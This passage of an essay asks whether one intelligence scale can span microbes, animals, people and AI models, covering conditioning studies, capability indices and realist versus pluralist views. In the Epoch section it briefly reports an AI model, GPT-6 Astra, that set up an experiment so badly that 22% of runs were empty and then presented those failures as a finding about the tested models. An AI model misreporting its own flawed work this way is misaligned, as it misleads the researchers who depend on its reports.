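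One of those reports came from Beatrice Gelber in the 1950s. Gelber repeatedly dipped a wire coated with edible bacteria into a dish of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism. Afterwards the cells gathered on a clean wire, while untrained cells did not. A critic, Donald Jensen, suggested that bacteria had come off the wire and the cells were just staying near the leftover food. Gershman and colleagues think such criticisms were less damaging than they seemed at the time, and that Gelber's work deserves another look.

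Later experiments have had similar difficulties. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* describes one in which *Paramecium* learned to avoid a vibration that had been paired with an electric shock. But the experiment did not rule out that shocks make the cells react more strongly to any stimulus. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (2019), De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues exposed amoebae to an electric field while a chemical attracted them to the side they would normally move away from. Many later moved toward that side in the field alone, and continued to do so for 44 minutes on average. The same group reported this behavior in more species in *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms*. Ignacio Loy and colleagues reviewed associative learning in invertebrates, plants and single cells in 2021 and found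 too little independent replication to be confident that single cells are capable of it.

It also matters whether the cell or its lineage did the learning. When *E. coli* gets warmer, it changes the activity of its genes almost exactly as it does when oxygen runs low. This makes sense for a bacterium that enters a mammal's gut, which is warm and has little oxygen. The cell inherits this response, which resembles a learned association, so the learning, if that is the right word, took place over many generations.

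Even perfect replication would not give us a common scale, though. People, mice and *Stentor* all habituate, but we can't rank their intelligence by how fast they do it, because it isn't clear that faster habituation is more intelligent. An animal that quickly learns to ignore a rustling noise may be eaten by a predator that makes the same noise.

### A program that passed an IQ test

Programs pose a different difficulty because they often do well on tests designed for people. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a program of under a thousand lines that scored close to the human average on several published IQ tests. It had a method for each of a few common kinds of question, such as number series, and could do nothing else.

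Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo argued in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012) that an IQ test is useful because people who do well on it tend to do well at other things, a connection psychologists established by testing people. The test can leave most of those other abilities untested because, in people, the score is a guide to them. Sanghi and Dowe's program got the score without having the abilities that usually accompany it in people.

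Today's language models do well at many tasks besides IQ tests, but we know this from testing them on those tasks, not from their IQ scores.

Hernández-Orallo has spent much of his career trying to design tests that don't depend on facts about people. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call his 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds* the most comprehensive attempt of this kind. In 2010 he and Dowe proposed a test based on Legg and Hutter's idea of scoring a subject by the rewards it earns in many environments, with changes to make it practical. Rewards could be negative as well as positive, so acting at random would earn about zero. No early mistake could ruin the rest of the test. The environments would start simple and get harder as the subject succeeded. The examiner could stop at any time, though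 a shorter test would give a rougher estimate. Subjects could take the test at different speeds, which would help in testing both people and programs.

The following year they and their colleagues tried a simplified version on 20 people and a basic learning program. Both had to collect rewards by moving among a few linked cells, and the program did about as well as the people. The researchers suspected that the test was leaving something out, and did not conclude that the program was as intelligent as a person.

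They were surely right, but this points to a difficulty for any universal test. Designers of IQ tests can check them against school results and other tests. If a test covers both people and programs, the main check available is whether its ranking looks plausible, even though we wanted the test in order to find out the ranking.

### Children and programs in the same arena

Hernández-Orallo also worked on the Animal-AI Environment, a simulated arena with tasks borrowed from experiments with animals. The arena has walls, ramps, boxes and green balls that serve as food. In one task, the player sees a ball roll behind a wall and has to look for it there. In others, the player has to go around a barrier or use an object to reach the food.

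Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues used it in 2022 to compare 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 AI programs, including the two best entries from a 2019 competition. The children and the programs were about equally good at simply finding their way to food. The children did much better when they had to take a detour, work out where food must be by elimination or remember that a hidden object still existed. Neither group did well with tools.

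The result about tools is odd, because children of that age use tools easily in real life. Moving a simulated object with a keyboard is evidently harder, so the low scores reflect the difficulty of the simulation as well as the children's ability to use tools. Macphail's objection therefore applies to children too. The programs were also specialists trained by trial and error in the arena, and were far less capable than current AI systems. In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues gave the tasks to language models that could interpret images. The models completed some of the tasks without any training in the arena, but children still did better. No animal took part in either comparison, although the tasks came from research on animals.

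### One number for many AI models

AI models have taken so many tests that comparing them is partly a problem of bookkeeping, because few models have taken all the same ones. The research group Epoch AI combines the results in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the index uses item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach. In its basic form, it gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and predicts the score from the gap between them:

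expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The number *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model tested on only some benchmarks can still be placed on the scale, because other models' scores link those benchmarks to the rest.

This requires abilities that rise together, and in AI models they do. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings. That is far above anything in the animal studies, but part of the correlation comes from mixing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, just as the oldest macaques did worse than the young ones. Among models of about the same age, the rankings may agree less. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*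 reports, for example, that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone.

Epoch found a larger difference when it tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes giving models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and checking the results against the standards the researchers apply to their colleagues. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of runs produced nothing, then presented these failures as a finding about those models.

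In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on their successors, which topped the index with roughly equal scores. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. None of the six models in the study met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task.

If one number determined how well a model performs, two models with the same number should do about equally well on a new set of tasks. A gap of 17 points is large, though it comes from a limited number of tasks at one organization. The index can still be useful, just as *g* is useful even though two people with the same IQ can differ in how well they write. But someone choosing a model for this kind of work would learn very little from the tie.

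Adding people to the scale causes a more basic problem. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried this in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). Most people find visual puzzles such as the ARC tests easy and do no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models have the opposite pattern. A single capability score can't represent both patterns, because the subject with the higher score should do better on every test. Such a model would have to score above the person to explain the science results and below the person to explain the puzzle results.

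The lab therefore gave each subject four scores, for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work on long tasks, and older question-answering tests. These four scores predicted withheld results much better than a single index did. By the end of August 2026, the best models scored higher in science than every group of people, including committees of experts. The lab thought this reflected broad recall more than an ability to do research. In fluid intelligence, the models were probably better than the average person but worse than experts, though this estimate predates GPT-6 Astra's results on the latest ARC test.

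The four numbers are less certain than they look. Only 6% of the possible combinations of subject and test had a score, and the average subject had taken about six tests. The lab had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with such assumptions, four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the groups of people differently, and in those runs the best models were still below average people on fluid intelligence.

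### How far the tests reach

No existing test runs from microbes through people to machines. Each covers part of the distance:

| Test | Who has taken it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation and conditioning | Single cells, animals, people | A faster or stronger response isn't clearly more intelligent |
| Primate Cognition Test Battery | Lemurs, monkeys, apes, young children and, in adapted form, ravens | Subjects need good eyesight and a way to handle or point at objects |
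| Animal-AI Environment | Children, AI programs | The controls can be harder than the problem |
| AI benchmarks with human scores | Adults, AI models | Most require language, and one number isn't enough |

People appear in every row, so they could perhaps extend the range by linking the battery for apes to the benchmarks for AI, just as item response theory links exams through students who have taken more than one. But the people in the second row were two years old, and those in the last were adults, some with doctorates. The method also assumes that the linked tests measure the same abilities, and nobody has shown that this is true of finding a hidden grape and answering a chemistry question.

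The link to microbes is weaker still. Habituation and conditioning are the only tasks in the table that anyone has given to both single cells and people, and neither produces a score that would rank one above the other. We can compare a chimpanzee with a lemur, or one AI model with another, on a scale supported by at least some evidence, but we don't yet have any scale for comparing a bacterium with a person.

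## Whether one ranking of such different systems makes sense

The missing scale for bacteria and people might be a gap that a better test could fill, or there might be nothing for such a test to measure. Oldenburg and colleagues use the name *intelligence realism* for the view that intelligence is one capacity, which every intelligent system has to some degree. They call the opposing view *intelligence pluralism*. Each view answers three questions:

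| Question | Realism | Pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| What is intelligence? | One computational process that all intelligent systems carry out, some better than others | Many processes with no common measure |
| How can we learn about it? | Science can discover the universal process | Only by studying each system in the environment and history that shaped it |
| Can we rank systems by it? | Yes, by how closely they approach the universal process | No, such comparisons are impossible or meaningless |

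People can combine answers from both columns. Someone might believe that a single process underlies all intelligence but still use separate tests for ants and chimpanzees, because nobody has a good universal test. A realist also doesn't have to place every system in a single ranking. Oldenburg and colleagues allow that different systems might be best under different limits on time or memory.

Realists can point to physics, which has universal laws even though stars and snowflakes look nothing alike. Pluralists answer that this comparison assumes intelligence consists of universal parts, which nobody has shown. The disagreement is easier to assess by looking at a particular animal.

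### Is a desert ant planning a route?

A desert ant wanders across nearly featureless ground in search of food, then heads straight home. It uses *path integration*, keeping track of how far it has walked in each direction and combining the results. An ant that has gone 30 meters east and then 40 meters north is 50 meters from its nest and should head about 37 degrees west of south. In a forest, with obstacles everywhere, an animal does better by remembering landmarks.

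Pluralists argue against realists that either there is no best way to navigate, or the best way depends on the environment and so is not universal. But a realist can accept that the best method varies, just as the best clothes depend on the weather. Someone who checks the forecast will still usually dress better than someone who always wears a coat.

The realist in Oldenburg and colleagues' exchange says that ants and people use different methods to solve the same problem, which is to plan a good path with incomplete information. The pluralist replies that "path planning" is a description that observers impose. On this view the ant merely follows a routine that happened to work for its ancestors, and it faces a different problem from a person because it is a different agent in a different environment. (The pluralist also says that ants follow chemical gradients, which fits ants that lay scent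 trails better than the desert ant.)

A 2006 experiment supports the realist. Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues let desert ants walk 10 meters to food, then glued stilts to their legs. On the way home, these ants walked about 15 meters before they started looking for the nest. Ants with shortened legs started looking after less than 6 meters. The ants were evidently measuring distance by their steps. Anyone who describes them as working out the way home can predict these mistakes, so the description captures something about the ant as well as about the observer.

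This doesn't show that the ant has less of what a human navigator has, because the two may face the same problem without sharing a general capacity. Before satellites, navigators at sea kept track of their speed and heading and did the same sum as the ant. They could also use the geometry behind it to survey a field, which no ant can do.

Pluralists also argue that if intelligence depends on the exact combination of a system and its environment, a fair comparison has to hold both constant, so we can only compare a system with itself. But this would rule out comparing even two ants. No two have exactly the same legs or live in exactly the same place, yet one can be better than another at getting home. Pluralists must therefore allow comparisons despite some differences in environment, and then it is hard to see why a frog and a chimpanzee could never face the same problem.

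### Intelligence as a bundle, like strength

In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander takes a position between the two, arguing that "intelligence" works like "strength". Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and gripping things. We can use one word without believing in a pure essence of strength because these claims are nearly always true or false together.

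Terms like "stronger" and "more intelligent" are less useful for close comparisons. Mike Tyson might beat Arnold Schwarzenegger at boxing and lose to him at lifting weights, and beyond those results there would be no fact about which was stronger. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but we can't say whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

Alexander also says that a word like "strength" would be worthless if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength and neither helped anyone win a fight. For intelligence, he cites a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and math scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam. That is almost as high as the 0.76 correlation between the grip strength of people's two hands.

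A person's mental abilities go together because good health, schooling and a well-developed brain help with many kinds of thinking. Arm and leg strength go together for similar reasons. The limbs have the same blood supply, hormones and age, and someone who trains one set of muscles often trains the others. Before we apply the term "general intelligence" to a compiler or a bacterium, we should ask whether anything ties its abilities together.

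Machines often lack such ties between abilities. A car jack can lift a ton but can't open a jar, so we could call it stronger than Mike Tyson only at one task. Alexander suggests that people, animals and artifacts that do better at SAT mathematics also do better at the verbal part. A pocket calculator is an exception, since it can do the arithmetic but not the verbal part. The compiler Clang is similar, because its ability to optimize loops doesn't help it understand a sentence. Language models fit his suggestion much better, since one network learns all of its abilities from the same training.

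One reader replying to the essay on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Excel calculates faster and more accurately than anyone, but denied that this makes it smarter at adding, since speed doesn't make a correct sum more correct. That seems right for sums, though in chess a faster search usually finds better moves. Another reader warned that modeling an AI on a person is like thinking of a car as a superhorse. A car is much faster than a horse, but it can't step over a log or feed itself on grass. Thinking of it as a superhorse would lead us to expect its speed to come with those other abilities, as it does in horses.

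A third reader ranked birds above ants and said that single-celled organisms have essentially no intelligence. The strength analogy only partly supports this ranking. *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, reports that some researchers doubt that abilities form a human-like bundle even in animals. In 2005 the biologist Michael Galperin proposed comparing bacteria by a "bacterial IQ" based on how many signaling proteins a species has for the size of its genome. Species that live in changeable surroundings tend to score higher than parasites that live inside other cells. But this score compares bacteria only with other bacteria, and it counts only signaling proteins. Nobody has shown that a bacterium with more of these proteins is also better at, say, defending itself against viruses.

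### Tooby's iron law

Alexander's bundle would not hold together if being good at one thing made a system bad at others. John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, argued for something like this in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015). He held that any mental program that helps with one kind of problem also "makes you stupid about others". The world is far richer than any brain, so a brain has to rely on shortcuts that ignore nearly everything, and each shortcut works only where its assumptions hold. Tooby concluded that there can be no master algorithm for general intelligence.

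The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam explain in *What is intelligent life?* that a squirrel, for example, freezes in front of a car because its natural predators notice movement. Freezing helps it avoid those predators but can get it killed on a road.

But many abilities don't make their owners worse at other things. Deep Blue couldn't drive a car, but it couldn't have driven one without its chess program either. Learning to read doesn't make a child worse at catching a ball. The law is probably false if "makes you stupid about others" means that every ability makes its owner worse at something else, and true but not very surprising if it means only that an ability doesn't help with everything.

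People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This doesn't refute Tooby's law, which is about separate programs inside a brain. A healthy brain might run all of them better, even if each one has its own blind spots.

Tooby also said that a brain would handle fewer problems badly if it had many specialized programs and could tell when to use each, though he thought some such problems would always remain. Choosing between programs can be hard. Tooby once got stuck halfway up a cliff because his fear of falling conflicted with the need to climb to safety. Still, a squirrel that froze for hawks and ran from cars would do better on roads than other squirrels and no worse in fields. So even if each program works badly in the wrong place, one whole animal can match or beat another at everything we test.

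Tooby also predicted that building larger systems would not be enough to produce general intelligence, and recommended building many specialized systems and connecting them. This part of the argument has held up poorly. Alexander's title refers to what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the bitter lesson: general learning methods with more computing power and data consistently outperform programs that rely on hand-built expertise. Language models have since become good at many kinds of work in this way. A defender of Tooby could say that training fills these models with specialized routines, and perhaps it does, but engineers didn't have to design those routines one at a time.

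### If surviving is enough

If we judge each organism only by how well it copes with its own circumstances, everything alive today seems to be intelligent. Oldenburg and colleagues raise this objection to pluralism themselves, and grant that a concept that applies to everything explains nothing. They suggest that it would then be more useful to study other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to others or how inventive it is compared with them.

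Bruiger (2021) writes in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* that, biologically, "intelligence is the ability to survive," and accepts that all living things are therefore intelligent. On this account, a compiler has no intelligence of its own because it doesn't keep itself going. It has only the intelligence it derives from the people who make or use it.

This definition gives odd results when circumstances change. Dodos did well on Mauritius until sailors arrived with rats and pigs, and they died out within a century, though they had not become less intelligent. A definition based on how many different conditions an organism can survive would rank tardigrades extremely high, because these tiny animals can dry out for years and recover. They have protective molecules that keep their cells intact, so this definition would measure toughness.

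Desmond and Haslam also consider every living species our equal at surviving, but they advise against saying that each has its own intelligence. They think "intelligence" is a label for a mixture of traits that helped our ancestors, and that we apply it when someone or something solves a problem in a way we didn't expect. Once we understand how ants do something clever, we are no longer surprised and stop calling it intelligent. This describes well how opinions about animals and machines often change. But surprise can't be the whole explanation, because nobody is surprised when an excellent mathematician solves an equation, and we still think it took intelligence.

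Pluralists can avoid the objection by requiring more than survival. Chis-Ciure and Levin borrow the psychologist William James's test of whether a system can reach the same goal by different means when circumstances change. A squirrel that finds a new way to a bird feeder after someone blocks the old one passes, but its habit of freezing does not. We could use this test to decide which systems are intelligent without ranking them. Similarly, we can say that sprinters and archers are athletes and most of their spectators are not, without deciding whether the best sprinter is a better athlete than the best archer.

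A debate about life on other planets shows why it helps to distinguish intelligence from survival. Mayr and Sagan (1996) disagreed in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* about whether to search for radio signals from other civilizations. Sagan, an astronomer, thought that intelligence would often evolve because, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Mayr, a biologist, answered that "life on Earth refutes this claim". He estimated that there may have been 50 billion species, only one of which became intelligent enough to found a civilization. Eyes, by contrast, have evolved dozens of times.

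Mayr offered two possible explanations: natural selection may not favor high intelligence, or high intelligence may be very hard to acquire, partly because brains use so much energy. Sagan could have accepted the second, since intelligence can be useful and still be hard to acquire. His qualifier "other things being equal" also leaves room for it, because an animal that needs much more food to run a larger brain is not otherwise equal to its rivals.

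Sagan and Mayr both assumed that an organism can survive without being intelligent. If intelligence were just the ability to survive, Sagan would have been saying only that it is better to be able to survive than not, and the success of bacteria would have counted against Mayr. They disagreed about what to count as a bacterium's achievements. When Mayr said that bacteria had not evolved smartness, Sagan replied that they had, because bacteria are our ancestors. Sagan was talking about the whole lineage, and Mayr only about the branches that are still bacteria.

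Slijepcevic, in *The Astrobiological Cat*, thinks Mayr and his opponent in the debate both underrated bacteria. He says Mayr believed it is better to be stupid than smart, but Mayr argued in the debate that high intelligence is extremely rare. Slijepcevic's own case for bacteria is that they turn sunlight into useful energy, filled the atmosphere with oxygen and exchange genes all over the planet. Bacteria have certainly changed the Earth more than we have. But a solar panel also turns sunlight into useful energy, and the oxygen was a waste product. We can learn little from these achievements about how bacteria would handle a problem that is new to them.

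### Do "learning" and "decision" change their meaning?

A knife and a cheese can both be sharp, but it makes no sense to ask which is sharper. Some philosophers think comparing how cells learn with how people learn is a similar mistake. In *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, Lee summarizes the complaint that people who call bacteria cognitive are misapplying the word or changing the subject.

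The best-known version comes from Fred Adams. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, Adams accuses researchers of using "learning", "memory" and "decision-making" loosely or metaphorically when they write about cells. Adams thinks that real cognition requires inner states that represent things, that can be wrong, and that can represent the same thing in different ways, as when someone knows that the morning star is bright but not that Venus is. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo report in *Are plants cognitive?* that Adams also claims plants and bacteria respond only to the here and now, in a fixed way.

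That further claim is too strong for bacteria. *E. coli* finds food by comparing a chemical's concentration now with its concentration a few seconds earlier. It also swims toward D-fucose, a sugar it can't digest, because D-fucose fits a receptor for a sugar it can digest. We might say the cell has mistaken one sugar for the other. Adams could reply that the receptor simply responds to a molecule's shape, and that only an observer would call this a mistake.

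Chis-Ciure and Levin answer Adams with the example of flatworms. A pattern of electrical activity in a flatworm's body determines how many heads it will grow if it is injured. Researchers can change the pattern so that it specifies a different number of heads than the worm has now. The pattern therefore seems to represent a future state. Tissues can also misread such patterns and grow abnormally.

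The worm example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only brains can store a goal. It doesn't show that the worm's tissue thinks, because a thermostat also stores a target that differs from the current temperature, and can register the wrong temperature if its sensor is faulty. The example also does little to meet the requirement about the morning star, and because it involves a body of many cells, it leaves open whether a single bacterium can store a goal.

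Carrie Figdor's objection, in *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?* (2022), is that we should classify mental abilities by ancestry, as biologists classify other traits. Biologists treat a bat's wing and a human arm as versions of the same trait, a forelimb, because both come from a common ancestor's forelimb. They don't treat a bat's wing and a butterfly's wing as the same trait, although both are for flying. Likewise, the fact that a cell and a mouse both store information doesn't show that they have the same ability. Chis-Ciure and Levin report that Figdor finds people in their field too free in describing what cells do.

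They answer that we can't observe a mind directly in any system, including other people. We can only find out which ways of describing a system help us predict and influence what it does. If treating a tissue as though it had a memory leads to new discoveries, they think the word is justified. This is a reasonable standard for choosing research methods, but it doesn't tell us whether the abilities are the same, which is what Figdor asked. It also makes ranking harder, since Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that such descriptions depend on the observer.

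In *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Cognition?*, Figdor (2024) considers ancestry, human thought and information processing in general to be three valid starting points for comparison. A person and a bacterium have a common ancestor, so a biologist can ask which of their abilities come from the same source. A compiler has no biological ancestors, and we can compare it with a person only by asking how each handles information.

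### Ranking only some of the pairs

The arguments so far allow some comparisons between different systems but not a complete ranking. The partial order that Yudkowsky fell back on fits this if we compare scores on tasks instead of resources. One system then ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

Suppose we give four tasks to a frog, a chimpanzee, a person and a compiler, and score them from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented:

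| Task | Frog | Chimpanzee | Person | Compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting around a barrier | 3 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Remembering where food is | 1 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Using an unfamiliar tool | 0 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Making a loop run faster | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

The person ranks above the chimpanzee, and both rank above the frog. The chimpanzee ties with the frog on the last task but still ranks higher because it is better at the others. The compiler can't be ranked against any of them, since it is the best at loops and can't do anything else.

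We can rank some systems without deciding how important each task is. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on at least one, it will have the higher total whatever positive weights we choose. If it does worse on even one task, some choice of weights will put it behind. Ranking systems only in the first case gives a partial order, which contains exactly the rankings that hold whatever the weights.

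Adding one odd task can undo a ranking. Suppose we add catching flies, at which the frog scores 9, the person 2, the chimpanzee 1 and the compiler 0. The frog is now better than the person and the chimpanzee at something, so we can no longer rank either of them above it.

A real experiment threatens the remaining pair. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat university students at recalling where numbers had appeared on a screen for about a fifth of a second. If we add this task and give the chimpanzee 8, the person 6 and the others 0, no ranking is left:

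| Pair | Four tasks | With flies | With flies and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and chimpanzee | Person higher | Person higher | Unranked |
| Person and frog | Person higher | Unranked | Unranked |
| Chimpanzee and frog | Chimpanzee higher | Unranked | Unranked |
| Compiler and any of the others | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |

We can sometimes challenge the odd task. Ayumu had practiced a great deal, and later experimenters found that people could do as well after practice. If both score 8, the person ranks above the chimpanzee again. We might also object that catching flies tests the frog's tongue, and let the person use any method, such as making a trap with an hour to prepare. But if people may use any tool, they may also use a compiler, and would then match it on every task. That would fairly measure what people can achieve, but it would credit the person with work that the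 compiler did.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is no way to combine all tasks into one score without arbitrary choices. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another, about equally plausible, might give a very different result. There are also always more odd tasks that could be included. The paper's examples include detecting electric fields in water and calculating a hundred digits of pi mentally, which people can't do. Yet Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

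That concession suggests a more forgiving rule, under which one system ranks above another if nearly every reasonable weighting puts it there. In the six-task example, we can vary the weight of one task while the other five count equally. The frog gets a higher total than the person only if catching flies has nearly half of the total weight, and few people would give it that much. The compiler gets a higher total than the frog if making loops faster has more than about 22% of the weight, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it should. Like Alexander's comparison with strength, this rule clearly ranks some pairs but not others.

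It won't satisfy someone who objects to the list of tasks itself. *E. coli* can recognize a virus's DNA and cut it within minutes, which no person can do unaided. Murphy would want that on the list, along with digestion and the healing of wounds, and could think of hundreds of similar tasks at which the bacterium wins. Someone who regards these as chemistry rather than problem-solving would leave them all out, and would then rank the person above the bacterium under almost any weighting.
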